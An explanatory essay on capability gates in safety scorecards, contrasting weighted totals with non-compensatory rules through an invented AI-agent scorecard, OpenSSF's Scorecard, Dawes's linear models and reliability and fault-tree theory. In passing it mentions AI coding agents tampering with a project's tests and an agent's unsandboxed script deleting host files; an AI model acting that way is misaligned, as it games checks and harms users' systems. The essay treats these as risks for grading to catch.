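# Capability gates in safety scorecards: when one missing property limits the whole grade

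## What a safety scorecard is and what a gate adds

A safety scorecard is a fixed set of checks on a system and a rule that combines their results into one grade. Regulators, industry bodies and researchers publish scorecards for hospitals, schools, software and AI products, largely because few readers will go through the individual results. A capability gate is an extra clause in the grading rule that caps the grade of any system lacking a particular protective property, however many other checks it passes. Adding a gate can lower a system's grade from B to D without changing any check result, and people who rely on the grade then need a way to tell which one to believe.

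Scorecard, a widely used tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), runs nearly twenty automated checks on a software project's code repository. One check covers known vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, and another covers whether contributors review code before merging it. Each check returns a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is an average weighted by risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. OpenSSF runs the tool every week on a million projects. It acknowledges that many combinations of results lead to the same overall score, so a reader can't tell from that score what a project does or doesn't do. Someone with one specific requirement, such as that the owners haven't archived the project, may do better to test for it directly.

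### An invented scorecard for AI agents

A smaller, invented scorecard makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It grades AI agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, for instance to run commands or send email. It has ten pass-or-fail checks, whose weights sum to 100. The wording of several checks follows *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which rates released versions of agents on 40 properties of this kind.

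| Check | An agent passes if | Weight | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of executed code | code it generates runs in a sandbox or container, away from the host machine | 15 | fail |
| Approval before irreversible actions | a person confirms any action that nobody can undo | 15 | pass |
| Secrets protected | the published code contains no passwords or keys | 10 | pass |
| Run limits | every run has a ceiling on steps, time or spending | 10 | pass |
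| Logging | someone can later reconstruct what it did | 10 | pass |
| Automated tests | its code comes with tests that run by themselves | 10 | pass |
| Input validation | its tools reject malformed inputs | 10 | pass |
| Pinned dependencies | the release names exact versions of the outside software it uses | 10 | pass |
| Documentation | its purpose and limits are there to read | 5 | pass |
| Disclosure contact | outsiders have an address for reporting security flaws | 5 | pass |

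The total is T = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of check i and xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An A starts at 90, a B at 80, a C at 70 and a D at 60; anything lower is an F. The example agent passes everything except isolation, so it scores 85 and gets a B.

Without isolation, any script the agent writes runs on the host machine with the agent's own permissions. Naik and colleagues give the example of a generated clean-up script that deletes files on the host or reads its secrets. Suppose the scorecard's designers add a gate that caps agents without isolation at a D. The agent keeps its 85 points, but its grade is now a D.

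### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

A weighted total is a compensatory rule: a good result on one check can make up for a bad result on another. The weights determine how much each result can offset the others. Caperna (2018) warns in *Step 6*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that weights in an average work as trade-offs and don't measure importance. On the invented scorecard, isolation is worth 15 points, and logging and a disclosure contact are together worth another 15. An agent that lacks only isolation therefore scores 85, the same as an agent that lacks only logging and a disclosure contact. The weights allow this trade-off even if whoever chose them meant only that isolation matters more than documentation.

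Scoring methods differ in how much a high score on one property can compensate for a low score on another. Caperna gives the example of a monkey choosing between three foods. The first scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, the second 1 for safety and 10 for taste, and the third 5 on both. The ordinary average ties the first two at 5.5, ahead of the third at 5. The geometric mean (multiply the two scores, then take the square root) gives 4.2, 3.2 and 5, so the third food ranks first and the dangerous one last. The geometric mean penalizes low scores more, but better taste can still make up for some of the danger.

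Under a non-compensatory rule, good results elsewhere cannot make up for certain bad ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes such rules for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Developers often judge this software by its character error rate, which counts turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 or dropping a minus sign about the same as a wrong letter in a paragraph of prose. Lonkar would set separate limits on errors in critical fields such as amounts and account identifiers, and a system that exceeded a limit would fail however well it read everything else. The framework is theoretical and has not been tested on real systems.

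A capability gate adds a non-compensatory rule to a compensatory total. In the example, the gated property is isolation, and an agent without it can get no higher than a D, the cap. Its final grade is the lower of the cap and the grade its total earns. Other gates cap a number or a level, or set the score to zero. A gate is binding, meaning it sets the final grade, only when the cap is below the grade the total earns.

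| Failed checks | Total | Grade from the total | Grade with the gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 85 | B | D | binding |
| Isolation, logging, automated tests | 65 | D | D | triggered, not binding |
| Isolation, logging, automated tests, input validation | 55 | F | F | triggered, not binding |
| Logging, disclosure contact | 85 | B | B | not triggered |

When the assessor can't find out whether the agent's code runs in isolation, the gate is undetermined. If the agent passes the other nine checks, its grade could be anything from a D (85 points, capped because there is no isolation) to an A (100 points, with isolation). Naik and colleagues, whose scheme also takes the lower of a score level and a gate limit, report the whole range in such cases and use its lower end as the headline grade.

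Published scorecards don't use the same terms for gates. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades AI coding agents on 100 software tasks, with partial credit for each criterion that a code change meets. A "blocker" in this scorecard caps the score below full marks, for example at 0.60 out of 1, while a "gate" reduces it to 0, for example when the agent has tampered with the project's own tests. Both are gates in the general sense, with different caps. The scorecard uses blockers because, with partial credit alone, a change that lacks an essential property could still score well by meeting the other criteria.

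Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that they used a weighted score instead of simpler pass/fail grading, which would require full marks, because four of their seven models earn full credit on only 1% to 4% of runs and would have looked nearly alike. With partial credit, those four models score between 32% and 40%. Adding a gate to a weighted total preserves these distinctions among systems that have the gated property, but loses some of them among systems that don't. On the invented scorecard, the agents in the first two rows have 85 and 65 points, but both get a D.

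### Could a bigger weight do the same job?

A gate limits the grade of agents without isolation and leaves other agents' grades unchanged. Giving isolation more weight could impose the same limit. If isolation were worth 35 points out of 100, no agent without it could score above 65, so all of them would get a D or lower. But the other nine checks would have to count for less, and every agent with isolation would get 35 points, however careless the rest of its engineering.

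*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) shows when a weighted sum makes the same decisions as a stricter rule, which refuses any system with a single failure. If every check is pass/fail and can fail by itself, the two agree in every case if and only if the lightest failure is enough on its own to trigger a refusal. The lightest checks on the invented scorecard carry 5 points, so the pass mark would have to be above 95. The formula would still be a weighted total, but passing other checks could no longer make up for a failure. Whether a rule is compensatory therefore depends on its weights and thresholds as well as its formula, so it is worth working through a few cases before trusting the label.

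### Two meanings of "capability"

In a capability gate, "capability" means a protective property of the system, such as isolation, which is how Naik and colleagues use the word. AI companies mostly use it to mean a model's skill that could do harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, lists such thresholds as a shared component. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. These thresholds apply when a model gains a dangerous skill, whereas a capability gate applies when a system lacks a protection. A model of any skill level can be part of an agent with or without that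 protection.

### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between the two kinds of rule comes from research on how people make decisions. Researchers had usually assumed that people add up an option's attributes, as in a weighted total. In *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making* (1970), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn examined two alternatives, a conjunctive rule that requires an option to reach a minimum on every attribute and a disjunctive rule that requires only one outstanding attribute. He approximated both rules with nonlinear functions, which fitted certain decision data better than a linear weighted total did.

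The word "certain" matters here because, as Ogilvie notes in a 1978 university thesis, *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, linear models approximated people's judgments well in a wide variety of situations and evidence for the alternatives was rare. Ogilvie also reports that Einhorn had shown the conjunctive rule to be more appropriate where false positives, meaning bad options that are accepted, do a lot of damage. Safety grading often looks like one of those situations. If the missing isolation is as serious as it sounds, the example agent's B is a false positive.

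Two years after Einhorn, Amos Tversky described a step-by-step rule related to the conjunctive rule in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972). A person considers one attribute at a time and drops every option that falls short on it. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by walking distance from the beach, then by guest reviews. The traveller would drop a two-star hotel on the beach at the first step, without considering its reviews.

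A capability gate is milder than either rule because it sets a minimum on only one property, and an agent that misses it gets a poor grade instead of being removed from the list. Its purpose is also different, since Einhorn and Tversky were describing how people choose, and a rule that describes choices well needn't produce accurate safety grades. Zabolotnii adds that compensation is acceptable for preferences, as when a traveller accepts a longer walk in return for a nicer room, but that with safety conditions it lets an agent violate one condition because it meets another.

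### The B and the D

Both of the example agent's grades follow correctly from their rules, so checking the arithmetic won't show which is better. The more truthful grade is the one that gives a more accurate idea of the agent's safety to a reader who sees only the letter. That reader will probably take a B to mean a sound agent with one or two minor problems. If one bad script could wipe the host machine, the D is more accurate.

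A gate doesn't always make the grade more accurate. An agent that never executes code has nothing to isolate, so a D for missing isolation would be wrong. Naik and colleagues leave the check out for such agents. The check can also be wrong. Zabolotnii tested a strict gate and a well-tuned weighted score on 79 faulty actions written by a separate AI model without access to the gate. Both let through the same 35 because they relied on the same detectors, which had missed those actions.

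There is little direct evidence on whether gates work better than weighted totals. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, found that none of the studies it covers compared the two for workplace placement. It says researchers should justify the thresholds, show that the scoring is consistent, examine false passes and false fails, and test whether gates improve on simpler rules before anyone uses gates for consequential decisions. These requirements seem just as reasonable for a gate on an AI agent or a hospital. The gate's designer also has to be able to explain when the lower, gated grade is more accurate than the ungated one.

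## How a weighted total hides a failed safety check

People who assign weights to a scorecard's checks usually intend the weights to show how important each check is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, quote an OECD document that recommends giving more weight to the components you consider more significant. Most designers of composite indicators (indexes that combine several statistics into one number, usually to rank countries) do this. Munda and Nardo prove Caperna's point that the weights in a sum are trade-offs, or rates of exchange, between components.

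### Weights as rates of exchange

The total is I = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of check i and xᵢ is its score. If a system loses one unit on check j, the total falls by wⱼ. Each unit gained on check r raises the total by wᵣ, so the system must gain wⱼ/wᵣ units on check r to make up the loss. On the invented agent scorecard, isolation has a weight of 15, so a one-unit loss on isolation is offset by gaining 1.5 units across checks of weight 10, or three units across checks of weight 5. This rate is the same for an excellent agent and a poor one because the total is linear in the scores.

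Munda and Nardo also argue that the weights can't be measuring importance, because they depend on the units chosen. Imagine a sustainability index in which €100 million of GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. With GDP in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the designer switches to GDP per head, the same trade-off might be one point against €100, and the ratio drops to 100, even though species matter as much as before. Putting every variable on a common scale doesn't help, because the weights then depend on the range of the data in the same way.

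Pass-or-fail checks are all scored from 0 to 1, so they avoid the problem with units, but in a weighted total, passing one check can still offset failing another. Munda and Nardo point out that in such an index, clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water.

According to Munda and Nardo, the only consistent way to choose weights for a sum is to ask how much of one variable the designer would trade for another. The designer compares two cases that differ on two variables and adjusts one case until neither seems better. For the agent scorecard, the question would be how much extra logging and testing would make up for running an agent without isolation. If the designer answers that no amount would, the method can't produce a weight for isolation.

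Weights are also a poor guide to which checks drive the results. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weight. If publication scores vary much more between staff than the other two do (a variance of 7 against 1), publications account for 78% of the variation in the index. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, the same researchers report a real case from a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but 24% of the measured influence, while the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% and 9% of the influence.

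When nearly every system passes a check, the rare failures have little effect on a scorecard's overall ranking, however serious they are. Suppose 95% of agents have isolation, half have automated tests, and the two are unrelated. If isolation has a weight of 15 and tests have a weight of 10, tests still account for more than twice as much of the variation in totals as isolation does.

Munda and Nardo conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance needs a different kind of rule, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. As Saltelli and colleagues describe it, the rule compares two systems at a time and gives each indicator's whole weight to whichever system does better on it. Writers on composite indicators call this non-compensatory, because a huge lead on one indicator counts no more than a small one. An agent without isolation could still win under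 this rule. If the example agent, which lacks only isolation, is compared with an agent that lacks only logging and automated tests, the second agent gets 15 for isolation, but the first gets 20 for logging and tests and wins.

*The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2019) observes that designers have mostly stayed with weighted averages anyway. One reason may be that the strict alternative is drastic. The paper cites proofs from 1975 that, under mild assumptions, the only strictly non-compensatory rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking is to rank everything on the most important criterion and use the next one only to break ties. This rule is much stricter than a gate. On the agent scorecard, it would make documentation matter only between agents that had tied on everything more important.

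### How many checks a weight can make essential

A heavy enough weight can make failing a single check fail the whole system, but only a limited number of checks can have weights that heavy. Let the weights sum to 1 and let t be the pass mark. A system that fails only check j, which has weight wⱼ, scores 1 − wⱼ. This is below the pass mark only if wⱼ > 1 − t, in which case we call the check essential. If k checks are essential, their combined weight is more than k(1 − t). That combined weight can't exceed 1, so k must be less than 1/(1 − t).

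| Pass mark | An essential check must weigh more than | Most checks that can be essential |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 3 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 |

The heaviest checks on the invented scorecard weigh 15%, so no single failure can keep an agent from a B, which starts at 80. Someone could reasonably want isolation, approval before irreversible actions, protected secrets, run limits and input validation all to be essential for a B. No set of weights can make all five essential, because each would have to weigh more than 20% and the total would exceed 100%.

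Four essential checks would together take up more than 80% of the weight, so any agent that passed those four would pass overall, even if it failed every other check. The other checks would have no effect on which agents pass. The same happens at every pass mark in the table once the number of essential checks reaches its maximum.

A designer who can set the pass mark as well as the weights can make a weighted total enforce essential checks. For example, five essential checks could be worth 3 points each and five ordinary checks 1 point each, with a pass mark of 18 out of 20. An agent that passes all five essential checks then needs to pass at least three ordinary ones. An agent that fails an essential check can score at most 17, so it fails overall. This weighted total makes exactly the same decisions as five gates plus a requirement to pass at least three ordinary checks.

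A weighted total can be set up to reject a system for one failure, but a reader who sees a score of 85% (17 points) would hardly guess that it means a disqualifying failure. The arrangement also breaks easily. If the designers add a sixth ordinary check and leave the pass mark at 18 points, an agent that lacks one essential property can pass with 12 points from the other four and 6 from the ordinary checks.

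### Diluting a failure with easy checks

Percentages are just as sensitive to added checks. Suppose the designers of the invented scorecard add ten 10-point checks that almost any agent would pass, such as having a licence, a version number and a list of past changes. The example agent passes all ten and now has 185 points out of 200. Its score rises from 85% to 92.5% and its grade from B to A, although its code still runs on the host machine without isolation.

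If a system fails checks with a total weight of F on a scorecard with a total weight of W, it loses F/W of the grade. Adding checks of weight E that it passes reduces that loss to F/(W + E). For the example agent, adding five easy checks is enough to reach 90% and an A. To keep isolation worth 15% of the longer scorecard, the designers would have to raise its weight from 15 points to about 33.

This can happen without anyone gaming the scorecard. Scorecards grow as people think of more things to check, and OpenSSF tells users of its tool that scores change as it adds and refines checks. But companies whose products a scorecard rates would still have a reason to suggest easy checks and argue against hard ones. If a gate caps agents without isolation at a D, the example agent gets a D on both the short and long scorecards.

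### A critical failure and nine out of ten

OpenSSF's Scorecard shows the same effect with real weights. Its standard set has 18 checks, not counting an experimental one. One is critical (weight 10), eight are high-risk (7.5 each), five are medium (5 each) and four are low (2.5 each), for a total weight of 105. The critical check looks for dangerous coding patterns in a project's workflows, the scripts that GitHub runs automatically when the project changes.

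A repository that scores 0 on the critical check and 10 on everything else gets:

10 × (105 − 10)/105 = 9.0

Including the experimental check, which is also critical, gives a score of 9.1. The weekly public scan omits three checks because they take too many resources to run at that scale, and the same repository would score 8.9 on the remaining fifteen.

The critical check has four times the weight of a low-risk one, so failing it lowers the score as much as failing four low-risk checks. A repository with safe workflows also gets 9.0 if it has no automated tests, no best-practices badge, no declared licence and contributors from only one organisation. These are shortcomings of a small or informal project, and a user might accept all four. Dangerous workflows are a more serious risk. OpenSSF (2026) warned in a March advisory that an automated attack campaign had already compromised several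 well-known projects through insecure workflows.

The total score doesn't distinguish a repository that failed the critical check from one that passed it. OpenSSF (2026) gave its own Scorecard repository a 9 in April, with full marks on the critical check. Raising that check's weight would help less than one might expect. If a repository failed only that check, its total would drop to 5 only if the check had a weight of 95, equal to the other seventeen combined.

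OpenSSF does publish the individual results as well as the total. *Scorecard v6* (justaugustus, 2026), a maintainer's proposal that the project adopted in March, will also add a label of pass, fail or unknown for each item on a published list of security requirements. The labels will appear beside the scores from 0 to 10 and won't change them. Readers who check the labels may find the failure there, but the total will still be 9.

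### Gates and a weighted score on the same cases

Zabolotnii compared the two kinds of rule on file writes proposed by an AI coding agent. Three detectors each check for a particular kind of risk. The gates refuse an action if any detector flags a risk. The weighted score adds up the weights of the detectors that flag one and refuses the action if the sum reaches a threshold. Both rules use the same detector results, so any difference in their decisions comes from how they combine them.

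The test set has 174 constructed cases, half of them faulty actions and half harmless actions of matching types. Of the 87 faulty actions, 63 should be blocked and 24 should go to a human reviewer.

| Rule | Admitted, should be blocked (of 63) | Admitted, should go to review (of 24) | Harmless, refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, published example setting | 56 | 24 | 0 |
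| Weighted score, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The example setting gives the three detectors weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, with a threshold of 0.6. No detector can reach the threshold by itself, and the two lighter ones together reach only 0.55. All seven faulty actions refused under this score had set off two detectors. In the earlier table's terms, a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a pass mark of about 40%. At that mark, a check needs roughly 60% of the weight to be essential.

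Zabolotnii's numbers come from an introductory example in a software vendor's documentation. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, which is too low for quarantine or even review. The vendor evidently knows of the alternative, because another of its guides sets a separate limit for each hazard.

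The third row of the table is more instructive. Zabolotnii first ran the score at the example setting, where it looked worse than the gates in every way that mattered, then tested 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, which changed the conclusion. Thirty of them matched the gates' decision in every case, including the two mistaken refusals, and all thirty had a threshold of 0.25 or lower.

To match the gates, a weighted score must refuse on the lightest failure alone. Let every weight wᵢ and the threshold τ be positive, and let mᵢ be 1 if detector i reports a risk and 0 otherwise. The gates refuse whenever any mᵢ is 1, and the score refuses whenever Σ wᵢmᵢ ≥ τ. Suppose also that for each detector there is some case that only it reports. Then the two rules agree on every case if and only if τ is no greater than the smallest weight.

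To prove it, first suppose that τ is no greater than the smallest weight. If no detector reports anything, the sum is 0, which is below τ, so both rules admit the action. If at least one detector reports something, the sum is at least the smallest weight and therefore at least τ, so both rules refuse the action. Now suppose that τ is greater than some weight wⱼ. If only detector j reports something, the sum is wⱼ, which is below τ, so the score admits an action that the gates refuse.

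Settings that make a weighted total match the gates also make every check essential, which is stricter than most scorecard designers want. An agent with no disclosure contact would fail, just as an agent with no isolation would.

The counts in the table are weaker evidence than the theorem. Zabolotnii wrote both the cases and the gates, and on the first run the gates admitted 7 of the 24 actions that needed review. The zeros come from a second run on the same cases, after the detectors were repaired. The code for the gates is private, so nobody else can repeat this part of the study. The 56 out of 63 result shows what one careless setting can do, but it isn't an estimate of how often weighted scores fail in practice.

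Both rules let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions that a separate AI model wrote. Zabolotnii put 17 of these outside what the detectors were meant to cover and blamed two on the test set-up. That left 16 genuine misses out of 62, or 26%, with a plausible range of 17% to 38% because there were so few cases. Changing the rule for combining results can't catch faults that no detector checks for.

The same limit applies to scorecards. If the invented scorecard had no check for isolation, the example agent would score 100% and no gate could lower its grade. OpenSSF's tool has similar gaps. justaugustus compared the tool's automated tests with the 59 security requirements behind the planned labels and found that they fully covered 8 and partly covered another 17.

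### Dawes's defence of simple sums

Weighted sums have a much better record than the last few pages might suggest. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) collected studies that compared them with human judgment. An "improper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights aren't statistically optimal. In the simplest version, the scores are put on a common scale and weighted equally. Dawes measured success by the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

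| What the studies predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
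| The value of ellipses under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and in three of the four studies that compared them, they also beat weights fitted to data. Dawes thinks this is because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' observations did.

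The exact weights matter little in such models, provided each has the right sign. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Disagreement over the exact weights is therefore less of a problem for a committee, but moving a few points around is also unlikely to fix the isolation problem, since a moderate change in the weights will leave most of the ranking as it was.

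Safety scorecards seem well suited to Dawes's method, because few of them have accident data from which to fit weights, and Dawes recommends simple sums when nobody can measure the outcome. The method requires that a higher score on each item should predict a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Isolation seems to meet this condition, but documentation may not, because a better manual adds little safety once a script can wipe the host machine. Even so, sums can tolerate a good deal of interaction between items. The hidden formula in the ellipse study multiplied the properties of each ellipse together in pairs, and an equal-weight sum still achieved 0.97.

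The defence is weaker on the kind of decision involved. Two critics had objected that correlations ignore how serious mistakes are, such as rejecting qualified students while admitting marginal ones. Dawes replied that they were treating a comparative choice as an absolute one. A graduate school with a fixed number of places needs only a good ranking, because it wants the best applicants it can get. Dawes thought most social choices were like this.

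Dawes even gives an example where lives were at stake. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted new ammunition, and the city couldn't agree on how to balance stopping power against injuries to suspects and bystanders. Researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on all three and weighted the three ratings equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power and was less likely to cause injury than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it. The police were going to carry some kind of bullet anyway, so the city only had to choose which kind.

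A safety grade often has to show whether an agent is safe enough to run on a particular machine. If none of the available agents has isolation, knowing which one is best doesn't settle whether to use any of them, since the buyer can go without. Accepting a dangerous agent can also do far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

A good average can also hide rare disasters. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they have sex. In the first study, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they fought. The formula counts a violent fight the same as an argument about the dishes. That may hardly affect its accuracy across 42 couples, but the formula would be a terrible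 way to decide whether someone is safe at home.

Dawes's evidence therefore covers the prediction of outcomes such as grades, ratings and diagnoses, where several imperfect signals each add some information and success means getting the order roughly right across a group. Detecting a disqualifying failure is a different kind of task. The five studies also compared sums only with human judgment and other sums, not with gates. A gate is also a fixed rule that someone writes down in advance, so the finding that formulas beat intuition is no reason to prefer one over the other. For ranking the agents that do have isolation, Dawes's advice seems sound, and equal weights might do as well as those on the invented scorecard.

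Dawes raises a problem for designers of gates. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although it had outperformed clinicians at the same task. Giving a B to an agent without isolation is also an obvious error, but a memorable mistake is weak evidence against a rule that does well over hundreds of cases. The argument for a gate has to rest on how much harm the failure can do and how little the other checks can reduce it.

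## Which missing properties should limit the grade

Whether other protections can make up for a missing one depends on how the system fails. Reliability engineers start from two simple models, one in which every part has to work and one in which any single part is enough. A gate suits the first kind of system but can mislead readers about the second.

### When every part has to work

A series system fails as soon as any of its parts fails. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the formula in its handbook chapter on product reliability. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs:

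R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A series system of five independent parts, each with a 0.99 chance of working, works with probability 0.99⁵ = 0.951. If one part's chance drops to 0.50, the system's drops to 0.99⁴ × 0.50 = 0.480, while the average of the five parts is still 0.892. Perfecting the other four parts would only raise the system's chance to 0.50. Multiplying by a number no greater than 1 can't raise a product, so a series system is never more reliable than its weakest part.

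The exact figure of 0.480 assumes that the parts fail independently. Without that assumption, the system's reliability still lies between 0.46 and 0.50, so 0.892 is far too high. The upper limit is 0.50 because the system can't work more often than a part it needs. The system's chance of failure is at most the sum of the parts' failure chances, 4 × 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.54, which makes its reliability at least 0.46.

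NIST also describes systems that work as long as any r of their n parts do. A series system is the case where r = n. A scorecard that weights its checks equally and sets a pass mark follows the same pattern. For example, ten checks with a pass mark of eight would suit a system that can survive any two failures. AI agents rarely fit this description, because the effect of two failures depends a lot on which checks failed.

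The structure of the series model helps identify the properties a system needs all at once to avoid a particular harm, even though scorecard checks aren't machine parts and nobody knows the probability that a disclosure contact "works".

### Tracing a failure back to its causes

Engineers find those properties with fault trees. As NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains, the analyst picks one undesired event, such as the loss of a spacecraft, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A cut set is any combination that is enough to cause the event, and a minimal cut set is one with no fault to spare. If a minimal cut set has only one member, that member is a single point of failure. NASA notes that these are often the weak links on which engineers concentrate their upgrades. (IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, has a gate based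 on how many faults a system can survive.)

Suppose the undesired event for the example agent on the invented scorecard is a script destroying files on the host machine. With isolation, this happens only if the model writes a destructive script and the sandbox fails to contain it. Without isolation, the destructive script is enough, and writing one is an ordinary mistake. The missing protection shortens the cut set from two events to one.

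A missing disclosure contact does much less harm. It could let an attacker exploit a security flaw that an outsider had noticed but couldn't report, but only if the attacker also finds the flaw and the developers haven't found it themselves.

Counting events is only a rough guide, since a single fault can be very unlikely and a pair of faults quite common. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), which sets out a method for nuclear plants, ranks cut sets by their number of events on the assumption that longer ones happen less often. Scorecard designers seldom have failure data, so counting events is a reasonable place for them to start.

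A scorecard with a gate on every check would be too pessimistic, because it would treat every failure as fatal. NASA gives the example of two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If every failure were fatal, the system would fail about 2 times in 1,000. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, after which the other amplifier keeps working. Only the remaining 10% could bring down the system by themselves, so the estimate falls to 2 in 10,000. The scorecard's designers would also have to define exactly what counts as a missing protection, because a short circuit in one of these amplifiers is fatal and an open circuit isn't.

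### When an attacker chooses the route

Unlike accidents, attackers can choose where to strike, so an average is a good measure of security only against attackers who don't look for the weakest point. Suppose a system has five entrances, four of which stop 99% of attempts and one of which stops 50%. An intruder who picks an entrance at random fails 89.2% of the time, which is the average of the five rates. An intruder who knows which entrance is weak fails only 50% of the time, and one who tries all five fails only 48% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

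Economists have studied the same patterns in public goods that many people contribute to, such as flood defences. They had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each member looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when any one person's success is enough for everyone.

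Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems that depend on the efforts of many programmers and administrators. It illustrates them with a city under attack, whose safety might depend on the total work that went into one wall, the height of that wall at its lowest point, or the height of the highest of several walls. A weighted total suits the first case, and a gate suits the second.

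Varian also shows how adding contributors affects a system's reliability when they all value success equally but differ in how hard they find the work. If reliability depends on total effort, it rises as more people join, because a newcomer may find the work easy. If it depends on the weakest link, it falls, because a newcomer may find the work very hard, and nobody else gains from doing more than that person does. An agent that uses tools from twenty developers has this weakest-link problem if a flaw in any one tool is enough to compromise it.

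Another of Varian's models adds an attacker and makes the chance of failure depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If effort costs the attacker less, the defender has to try as hard as it can and the attacks continue anyway. By this reasoning, a missing protection could make each attack more likely to succeed and also make attacks worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have tried.

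### When one barrier makes up for another

In Varian's city with several walls, by contrast, a gap in one wall needn't matter if any of the others can keep the enemy out. NIST calls this the parallel model. The system fails only when every part has failed, so if the parts are independent, you multiply their chances of failure. Two independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time both fail 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time.

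A gate on each barrier would then produce bad grades. Suppose one system has both barriers and fails 1% of the time, while another has only one barrier, but a better one that fails 0.5% of the time. The gates would cap the second system's grade, although it is safer. Here it would make more sense to require at least one adequate barrier.

Redundancy can make a system much more reliable. In a NIST example, a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. A spare computer that switches on when the first one fails raises that chance to 81%. A rule that capped the grade of any probe with a failed computer would mark down probes that were still working as planned.

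All of this depends on the barriers failing independently, but a common cause can defeat several at once. NASA gives the example of identical valves with the same manufacturing defect. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* describes a method for nuclear plants that treats a common cause as a single point of failure if it is enough by itself to make the system fail, however many backups it disables.

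Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together, which is no better than a single layer. They also checked seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They suggest that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

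Most real barriers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of only 0.25 between their failures raises the joint failure rate from 1% to about 3.3%. Depending on the correlation, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. This range is much wider than the one for the series system above, so justifying reliance on a backup takes more evidence than arguing against reliance on an average.

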